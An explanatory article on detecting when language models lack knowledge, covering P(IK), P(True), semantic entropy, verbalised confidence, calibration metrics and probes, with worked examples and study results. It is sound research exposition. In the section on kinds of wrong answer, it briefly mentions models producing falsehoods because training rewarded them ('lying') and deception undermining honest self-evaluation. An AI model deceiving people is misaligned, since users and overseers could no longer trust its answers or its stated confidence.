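# Detecting when a language model does not know the answer: P(IK), P(True) and semantic entropy

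## What it means for a model not to know an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer whether or not it learned the relevant fact in training. Without that fact, it often produces a fluent, specific and false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. Hallucinations read just like true answers, so the wording does little to help users tell them apart. Researchers have therefore looked for other signals that a model is guessing.

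Much of this work rests on three measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a trained predictor's estimate, from the question alone, of how likely the model is to know the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues studied both in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). To test any of these measures, a researcher must first decide what counts as a model knowing something, which depends on how the model arrives at an answer.

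### From a question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and these probabilities add up to one. A sampling routine picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product over its tokens:

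$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$th token of the answer and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Whoever runs the model chooses how the routine picks each token. It can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same answer every time, apart from numerical noise. It can also draw at random, with a setting called temperature, $T$, controlling the draw. The routine raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and a token with probability 0.3 comes up in about 30 draws out of 100. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal.

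How often a model answers correctly can depend on the decoding method, even when the model's own probabilities stay the same. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns probability 0.6 to "Sydney", 0.3 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Melbourne" (treating each as a single token). At temperature 1, it answers correctly 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so it is correct about 20% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it always answers "Sydney".

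A single answer is weak evidence of what a model has stored. Even greedy decoding may miss the model's most probable answer, because the most likely first token can lead into an answer that is less probable as a whole. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold but fail to produce, points out that a model can generate a wrong answer while assigning a higher probability to a correct one.

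### Knowing as a success rate

To deal with this, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and graded each one against an answer key. The share of correct answers is the sampled success rate. If 20 of the 30 are right, the rate is 0.67; in the Australian example it would be near 0.3. When they needed a yes or no, they counted a question as known if the rate was above 0.5. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, so few questions had a rate above 0.5 that they sometimes used 0.25 instead.

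This behavioural definition describes how often a model answers correctly under stated conditions. It does not imply that the model believes anything or is aware of what it has stored. The rate depends on those conditions. Kadavath and colleagues put ten worked examples before each trivia question because their grader compared strings and would have failed an answer in the wrong format. The measured rate is also only an estimate, with a standard error of about nine percentage points for 30 samples and a true rate of two thirds.

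A model can also answer correctly at a high rate without having what most people would call knowledge. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, gave Kadavath and colleagues the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers in that range at random will be right about three times in four.

Later researchers have kept the idea but varied the settings. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws 32 answers at temperature 0.5 and sorts facts into tiers, including "highly known" (0.85 and above) and "maybe known" (0.30 to 0.85). *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) compares a model's prediction of its own accuracy with its measured accuracy over repeated samples. Because these studies sample differently, a fact that counts as known in one study may not count as known in another.

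Other definitions differ more. In *Inside-Out*, a model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores correct answers above plausible wrong ones, regardless of what it writes. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, call knowledge accessible if any change to the question's wording, the instructions or the decoding settings produces a correct answer. They tried 30 paraphrases per question. Among the questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly under some other condition, the median share of paraphrases that produced a correct answer was 17% for the Gemma model and 13% for the Llama model. Kim and colleagues count those facts as accessible, while a cut-off of 0.5 would generally class them as unknown.

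Kim and colleagues' test suits a developer who has to decide whether better prompting could fix an error or the model needs new information. The sampled success rate is more useful to a user who will ask once and wants to know the chance of a correct reply. P(IK) was built to predict this rate.

Papers use P(IK) for both the predicted chance that a model will answer correctly and the measured rate at which it does. Kadavath and colleagues used it for the prediction and called the measured rate "ground truth P(IK)", but later papers differ. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses P(IK) for the share of correct answers among 20 samples at temperature 1. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a classifier that outputs a prediction before the model has generated anything. A P(IK) of 0.4 could therefore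 mean that 8 of 20 answers were right, or that the predicted chance of a correct answer is 40%. It is safer to use P(IK) only for the prediction and to call the measurement the sampled success rate.

### Kinds of wrong answer

A model with a sampled success rate of zero on a question might have given 30 different wrong answers, or the same wrong answer 30 times. Comparing the answers with one another would reveal a problem only in the first case.

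Farquhar and colleagues call answers confabulations when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draw). In their example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug aimed at one particular mutation of a protein called KRAS. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the correct mutation, G12C, and sometimes a different one, G12D. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford group, turns this into a practical test, which is to ask the same question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes. Because the model sometimes answered correctly, the Sotorasib example also shows that the success rate on a question that produces confabulations can be above zero.

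A language model can give the same wrong answer each time it is sampled. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They take the model's greedy answer and draw 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent, and if even one sample differs, it is inconsistent. Two answers mean the same thing if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. According to Farquhar and colleagues, one likely cause of repeated errors is a common misconception in the training data, which the model has learned as thoroughly as it learns facts.

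Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two further cases from confabulation. A model may produce a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so, which they call "lying". Or it may reason or generalise badly in a systematic way, so that it repeats the same error. In both cases the outputs may all agree. Deliberate falsehood is also a problem for P(True), because the model judges its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not address deception, and that deception would counteract the trends they had found in honest self-evaluation.

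Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues approached the matter from the side of knowledge. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, classify wrong answers by whether the model has the correct fact and by how certain it is of the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the fact | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

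One study counted a model as having a fact if it answered correctly and consistently when asked directly. The study then looked for differently worded prompts with the same meaning that made the model answer wrongly. To check this sorting, it altered the models' internal activations to push them toward true answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors where the model had the fact and less than 8% of those where it did not. That is decent evidence that the distinction between having and lacking a fact is real, though all three models tested were small (7 to 9 billion parameters). A model can also be wrong while certain, or wrong about a fact it has, so "the model does not know" and "the model is uncertain" are separate claims.

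In the Oxford work on semantic entropy, a "confabulation" is an error that varies with the random seed. Kim and colleagues give the word almost the opposite meaning: an error that persists, with no expression of doubt, under every rephrasing and decoding setting they try. They chose the term for its clinical sense, in which patients with brain damage fill gaps in memory with false stories. They call an error that some rephrasing corrects a "semantic illusion", and they don't count a reply such as "I'm not sure" as a hallucination. The Sotorasib error would be a semantic illusion under their definition, since the model sometimes gets it right. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers, so readers can't tell which sense applies from an author's name.

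### What the methods read

Every method for catching wrong answers has to read some trace of the model's processing, and there are three main places to look.

Some methods sample several answers and measure how much they differ, either in exact wording (naive entropy) or in meaning (semantic entropy). Others ask the model to judge an answer, as P(True) does. A simpler version, verbalised confidence, has the model write down a percentage. A third group uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model holds internally for each token at each layer. This group includes P(IK) and probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from hidden states. An accuracy probe learns from labels marking the model's answers as correct or incorrect. A semantic entropy probe learns to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, so it doesn't need those labels.

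The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes scores for a question from scores for a particular answer to it. Semantic entropy and P(IK) score the question, so every answer to it gets the same score. P(True) scores one answer, so it can in principle separate a sampled answer that happens to be right from one that is wrong.

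The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | Scores | Correctness labels | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive entropy | question | no | yes | no |
| Semantic entropy | question | no | yes, or counts of answers | no |
| P(True) | answer | optional, as examples in the prompt | yes | no |
| Verbalised confidence | answer | no | no | no |
| P(IK) | question | yes | no | yes |
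| Accuracy probe | question or answer | yes | no | yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | question or answer | no, but semantic entropy scores for training | no, once trained | yes |

One variant of semantic entropy needs no token probabilities because it counts how many samples share each meaning. Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4, which did not expose probabilities when they ran their experiments. P(True), as Kadavath and colleagues compute it, is the probability of a token, so a user who sees only text would have to approximate it, for instance by asking the model for its verdict many times and counting how often it says "True". Kang and colleagues nevertheless classify P(True) as a black-box method, meaning one that needs only the text a model returns.

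These requirements rule out many methods for outside users of closed commercial models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found no leading provider that exposes hidden states, and none of its 13 methods based on token probabilities, hidden states or attention could run on the three closed models it tested. Token probabilities are also becoming scarcer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most 5 candidate tokens per position, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. Google withdrew them from its Gemini models starting with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and found that 164 of the 710 model endpoints that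 responded (23%) returned token probabilities. An outside user of a closed model can therefore often use only repeated sampling and verbalised confidence, while the developer, or anyone running an open-weight model, can use every method in the table.

Verbalised confidence and probes need less compute per answer than sampling methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the first two at about one run of the model, and sampling methods at one run per sample. Probes need so little compute at this stage because their developers did the extra work earlier, when they collected training data.

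### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose a method gives each of four questions a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the model is more likely to know the answer. The model knows the answers to two of them, which score 0.9 and 0.6, but not to the other two, which score 0.7 and 0.2.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank the questions. It is the chance that a randomly chosen known question scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Here the known questions have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and the unknown ones 0.7 and 0.2, which makes four pairs. The known question scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. When a test scores answers instead of questions, each pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and the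 calculation is the same.

Scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that the model correctly answers about 70% of the questions scored around 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from this. The questions are sorted by score and divided into groups, and the ECE is the average gap between a group's average score and the share of its questions the model knew. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups of equal size. The example here has only four questions, so it uses two groups. The upper group (0.9 and 0.7) has an average score of 0.8, but the model knew one of the two answers, a gap of 0.3. The lower group (0.6 and 0.2) has an average score of 0.4, and the model again knew one of the two answers, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is therefore 0.2.

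The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a known question and 0 for an unknown one:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - c_i)^2 = \frac{0.1^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.2^2}{4} = 0.175$$

A lower Brier score is better. Assigning 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, so 0.175 is better than having no information. Most of the penalty comes from the unknown question that was assigned 0.7. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, and it doesn't require grouping the predictions. Hsiao preferred it for tasks with 300 examples each, where the choice of groups made calibration error too noisy.

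Ranking and calibration can come apart completely. Here are the same four questions under three sets of scores:

| Known questions | Unknown questions | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| 0.30, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.266 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |

The scores in the middle row rank the questions perfectly, and a user who declined every question scored below 0.2 would make no mistakes. But they are badly wrong as probabilities, because they give less than a one-in-three chance to two questions that the model knows. The scores in the bottom row are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the questions apart.

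Published results also show that a signal can rank answers better and still be worse calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence with the probabilities of its answer tokens on 7,227 trivia questions. The token probabilities ranked answers very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74, but were clearly worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.20 against 0.13. Kadavath and colleagues saw a wider gap between ranking and accuracy as a probability when they trained a P(IK) predictor only on trivia and tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was 0.928 and its Brier score was 0.194. Training on arithmetic as well raised the AUROC modestly, to 0.987, and cut the Brier score to 0.042.

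Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A few labelled examples can be enough to fit a rescaling that corrects the scores, and any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that raising the temperature of their answer probabilities to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. On a two-way choice, that adjustment turns a 0.99 into about 0.86. Such rescaling can't fix a poor ranking, because the score lacks the information needed to separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't.

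The mix of questions can also make a method look better than it is. If a model knows the answer to one question in ten, giving every question a score of 0.1 earns a Brier score of 0.09, which looks much better than 0.175, but the AUROC is only 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own GSM8k results. The model got most of those problems wrong and P(IK) was low for them, so these easily predicted failures dominated the Brier score.

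## P(True): asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, where they could compare the models' probabilities with how often the models were right. They then moved on to P(True), using answers the models had written themselves. They used four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). All four were base models, trained only to predict text and not further trained to be chat assistants.

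### From lettered options to True and False

The multiple-choice prompt contains a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the researcher reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. If the question asks for the first president of the United States and the options are (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, a good model puts most of its probability on (B). Without the list, the model would spread its probability over "Washington", "George Washington" and many longer phrasings, so the probability of any one phrasing would not show how confident the model was that the answer is Washington.

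When the prompt listed the answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks from many contributors, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples (five-shot) instead of none (zero-shot). It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full, as BIG Bench's standard format requires.

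But a model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options. It can rank Washington above Obama and Jackson without being able to tell whether Washington is correct. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", so the model had to judge whether any of the other options was good enough. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 solved examples didn't help.

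Later models had the same weakness. *None of the Others* (2025) tested models in English and Spanish on questions where "none of the others" was the right choice. Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model, and some models did worse than random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than 85% of its accuracy. According to the paper, models have probably learned from their training text that this option is rarely correct.

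If so, the phrase itself is part of the problem, and a format without it should do better. The result of Kadavath and colleagues' next experiment is consistent with this. They paired each question with its correct answer and, separately, with one randomly chosen wrong answer, and asked the model whether each answer was true or false. The largest model was again well calibrated, except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. This format also needs no list of alternatives, so it works for an open question with a single proposed answer.

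### Judging a sampled answer

In the full method, the model first answers a question at temperature 1. A second prompt repeats the question, gives that answer as the "proposed answer", and offers two choices, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues tried this on trivia, arithmetic, Lambada (which tests filling in a missing word in a passage), GSM8k and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On GSM8k and HumanEval, the model judged a whole written solution.

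A model's own answers are harder for it to judge than the options in a test, because it gave a reasonable probability to any wrong answer it sampled, while a wrong test option may look obviously wrong. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge one another's answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model, and larger models were better judges.

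When the prompt contained six fixed examples written by the researchers but none from the task itself, P(True) was typically close to 50%. The largest model's correct answers still tended to score higher than its wrong ones, but the scores were poorly calibrated. On arithmetic, almost every answer scored above 50%, whether it was right or wrong.

Putting 20 judged examples from the same task in the prompt improved calibration much more than AUROC. This would make sense if the model could already rank its answers but gave scores in the wrong range. For example, scores of 0.52 for every right answer and 0.48 for every wrong one rank the answers perfectly but are poorly calibrated, and a few examples may be enough to spread the scores out. However, this method requires answers from the same task that are already marked right or wrong.

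A variant of the prompt shows the model more of its own answers. The researchers sampled five answers, listed them as "brainstormed ideas" and then asked the model to judge one of them. In their example, the question is who was the third US president, the ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, and the answer to judge is Monroe. The list lets the model compare Monroe with the correct answer, Jefferson, which appears twice.

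The list helped considerably on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic, but less on code and worked mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues don't explain the difference, though another of their results suggests a reason. When they sampled many programs for the same HumanEval problem, the larger models often wrote several different ones that all worked, so differences between programs are weak evidence of an error. Solutions to a mathematics problem can also reach the same number by different routes, and the model would have to follow each one to see that they agree.

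To see whether P(True) was useful in practice, Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers that scored above 0.5. These were correct much more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. The researchers concluded that as models grow, they improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. The Brier scores for code and mathematics don't show this trend, because the smallest models failed nearly every problem, which makes a low Brier score easy to get.

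### After training on human feedback

Most people use models that have had instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests, and often reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues expected the feedback stage to harm calibration because it pushes a model's probabilities towards whatever earns the most reward. As described earlier, a single temperature of 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests, which suggests that training had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment could not fix.

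More recent models show the same exaggeration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) asked five open chat models whether their own answers were correct, with no examples in the prompt. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". On trivia, the scores ranked answers well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86, but the calibration error was between 0.18 and 0.41. The scores clustered near 0 and 1, whereas the zero-shot scores of the 2022 base models clustered near 0.5.

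Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Learning to predict text tends to make a model's probabilities match how often things occur. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing the better-scoring output, so many updates can turn even a slight advantage into a probability close to 1. They then trained Qwen3-4B, one of the five models, further on examples of the desired output. Across seven tasks, its average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The training data covered all seven tasks, so this doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to new tasks.

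Instruction-tuned models are also overconfident in their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that their base models had no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's, but a chat model's input marks which text came from the user and which from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six chat models the same answers to MMLU questions, sometimes as the user's suggestion and sometimes as the model's own reply. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average and the calibration error was 9.8 points higher.

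Changing the temperature can't remove a bias like this. On a two-way choice, a higher temperature pulls every score towards 0.5 but never moves a score across it, so a wrong answer that scores 0.7 will still count as "True". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which needs no retraining. Their test was somewhat artificial, though, because they asked about all four options for each question, so many of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen.

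That change doesn't restore the base models' calibration. In the same study, the average calibration error of P(True) was about 0.10 for the six base models and 0.29 for their chat versions. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, whose error rose from 0.02 to 0.65. So we can't assume that a chat model's P(True) is as well calibrated as the 2022 scores were, though it may still be useful for ranking answers.

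### Confidence stated in words

Outside users of closed models often have to rely on verbalised confidence, a number the model generates as text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that this number may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning rather than an internal probability. Models also tend to round, as people do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

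*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable, using DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, and 270 questions from five sets of factual and mathematical problems. Podolak and Verma controlled how long the model reasoned by cutting it off at a limit or by adding the word "Wait" when it stopped too early. With no reasoning, the model was overconfident, and its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC reached 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and rose as high as 0.88 with more.

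Reasoning also raised accuracy, from 41% to 63%, but that doesn't account for the whole gain. On factual questions, longer reasoning did not improve accuracy, yet AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84 with about 220 tokens. This is close to the 0.89 that semantic entropy achieved with a similar number of tokens.

Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no stored measure of its uncertainty to report. On their account, reasoning works like sampling, in that possible answers come up in the text and the final percentage summarises how much they competed. To test this, they gave the reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o mini, and had it predict which answer DeepSeek would settle on. The second model's uncertainty detected DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (AUROC 0.84 against 0.85).

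This shows that the reasoning text contained a usable signal, but it doesn't rule out that the model had others. The instructions told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so the text probably expressed doubts explicitly, which the second model could use. The two models' scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.57. A model may also hold information that it doesn't state. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

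Longer reasoning has not always helped. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, which often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They then raised the reasoning effort of two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

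The two studies are compatible because reasoning can make the model's confidence in right and wrong answers easier to tell apart while making both too high. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning and measured ranking, while Mei and colleagues compared models that were already reasoning and measured calibration. Mei and colleagues also asked the model, in a fresh session, to look for flaws in its earlier reasoning and then state its confidence again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

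The type of question matters too. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model, with a reasoning model built on the same base:

| | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, competition mathematics | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error, SimpleQA | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, SimpleQA | 0.62 | 0.61 |
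| Questions declined, two factual tests | 2,492 | 76 |

Training on reasoning made the model's stated confidence much more useful for mathematics but not for facts. It also nearly stopped the model from declining to answer, and only 3.7% of the extra answers it attempted were correct. Size seems to matter, because the much larger DeepSeek R1 was better calibrated on SimpleQA than the chat model DeepSeek-V3 (0.32 against 0.52, where lower is better), though it too declined far fewer questions.

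Rewarding a model for accurate confidence might seem the obvious solution. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, explain why it can fail. Across three small open reasoning models, fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model actually produces, so a model that hardly ever states low confidence gets little chance to learn when it should. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for value $i$ is then

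$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for that value before conversion to a probability. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, $\pi_i$ is 0.001, and the signal stays tiny even when 0.3 would have been the right number.

In their experiment, training Qwen3-8B this way lowered its calibration error but did not improve its AUROC. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues therefore first teach the model to use the whole scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer halfway between the success rate for that question and the answer's own result, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the success rate is 0.6, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Starting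 reinforcement learning from a model trained on these targets improved both calibration and ranking with all five methods they tried.

This target mixes two quantities that *CALIBER* (2026) separates. Confidence stated before reasoning can only estimate whether the model can solve the question, as P(IK) does. Once the model has reasoned its way to an answer, its stated confidence can estimate whether that answer is right, as P(True) does.

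### What the judgement draws on

When a model judges its own answer, it could just be repeating how probable the answer was when it wrote it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, with Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 trivia questions. After the model answered each question and stated its confidence, they showed it the answer again and asked it to reply "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct, which is much the same test as P(True).

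Gemma answered "Y" to confirm 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of its answers were right, a "Y" raised the chance that an answer was correct to only about 82%, while an "N" lowered it to about 16%. Gemma was better at spotting wrong answers written by another model, even plausible ones, which fits the 2022 finding that models judge their own samples less well than the options in a test.

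The probabilities of the answer tokens did not explain these verdicts. Among the wrong answers, they were no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while its stated confidence reached 0.74. The extra information may come from an evaluation the model has already made. An earlier paper from the same group, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), found that models evaluate an answer as they finish writing it, store the evaluation at the position just after the answer, and use it later when asked for their confidence.

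Kumaran and colleagues looked for the same signal in the verdicts by training a probe to predict them from the hidden state at the line break after the answer. The model reads from left to right, so this state can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.986. The best prediction without hidden states combined the answer's probability, the stated confidence and whether the answer was right, and it reached 0.908. Among wrong answers alone, the gap was wider, 0.958 against 0.715.

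A probe like this might rely only on superficial features of the text, such as certain words or the length of the answer. As a control, the researchers trained a predictor on 202 such features, covering word frequencies and lengths in the question and answer. It reached an AUROC of only 0.564, so these features can't account for the probe's success. The control is less informative about deeper properties of a question, such as its difficulty, so the researchers also added each question's sampled success rate to their statistical model. The probe still helped to predict whether Gemma would change its answer.

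They also tested whether the signal affects the verdict. When they scrambled Gemma's internal representation of the answer, the model almost entirely lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in one middle layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Replacing only the hidden state at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. The signal at the line break is therefore enough to support the judgement but isn't its only source.

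The 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is true. A probe that copied the verdict almost perfectly would still accept about two thirds of the wrong answers. However, the hidden state did contain some information that was missing from Gemma's replies. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict were almost useless for predicting whether the new answer would be right. The probe did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.614. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

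## P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK) requires only the question, while P(True) requires a finished answer to judge. A system can therefore use P(IK) to decide, before generating an answer, whether to search for a source, pass the question to a stronger model or decline. Language models don't provide this estimate by default, so Kadavath and colleagues trained one using each model's own record of right and wrong answers.

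### How the training works

The training labels come from the 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 answers to a trivia question are right and 10 are wrong, the researchers add 30 copies of the question to the training set, 20 labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Because the copies all have the same text, the predictor can learn only the proportion of right answers from them.

A language model's ordinary output turns the hidden state at each token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added a second output, a "value head", which turns the hidden state into a single number that converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

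Training adjusts this probability to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the head predicts $p$ for the example question, the 30 copies together have a loss of

$$L(p) = -20\ln p - 10\ln(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{20}{p} = \frac{10}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the model answers a question correctly in two thirds of its samples, the average loss per copy of the question is lowest, at 0.64, when the prediction is also 2/3. The loss is 0.69 at a prediction of 1/2, 0.84 at 0.9 and 1.54 at 0.99, so it heavily penalizes near-certainty about a question that the model gets wrong a third of the time.

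Using one copy of the question with the label 0.67 would put the minimum of the loss in the same place, and the researchers used many copies only for convenience. The training signal is noisy because identical questions carry opposite labels, so they found it important to use larger batches than usual, of 7,680 examples each.

For a new question, the predictor has no record of past answers to it. It can only use what the question has in common with the training questions, so its score is roughly the success rate on similar questions. This works as long as new questions are like the training questions.

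The value head outputs a score at every token, but training used only the score at the last token of the question, which is P(IK). Researchers can also track the score at earlier tokens to see how it changes as the question gets harder or easier.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried replacing the value head with a question to the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?", and trained it to reply with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would then help it with unfamiliar tasks, as they had with P(True). Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the value head, though they thought the idea worth returning to.

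Training the value head changed all of the model's parameters, at a third of the learning rate used in the original training. The predictor may therefore rely on features that this extra training created, so its success doesn't show that the original model already contained an estimate of its chance of answering correctly. The extra training could also have changed how well the model answers questions, in which case P(IK) would describe the model's ability before that training.

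### From trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained the first predictor only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, then tested it on arithmetic, the missing-word test LAMBADA, GSM8K word problems and writing Python functions. The arithmetic ranged from "What is 4 plus 9?" to three-digit multiplications with a further step. The Python tasks came from public code on GitHub, and an answer counted as correct if the function passed its tests.

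A second predictor trained on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python, so GSM8K was new to both. These are the results for the 52-billion-parameter model, with 0.5 as the cut-off for a known question on every task:

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
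| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
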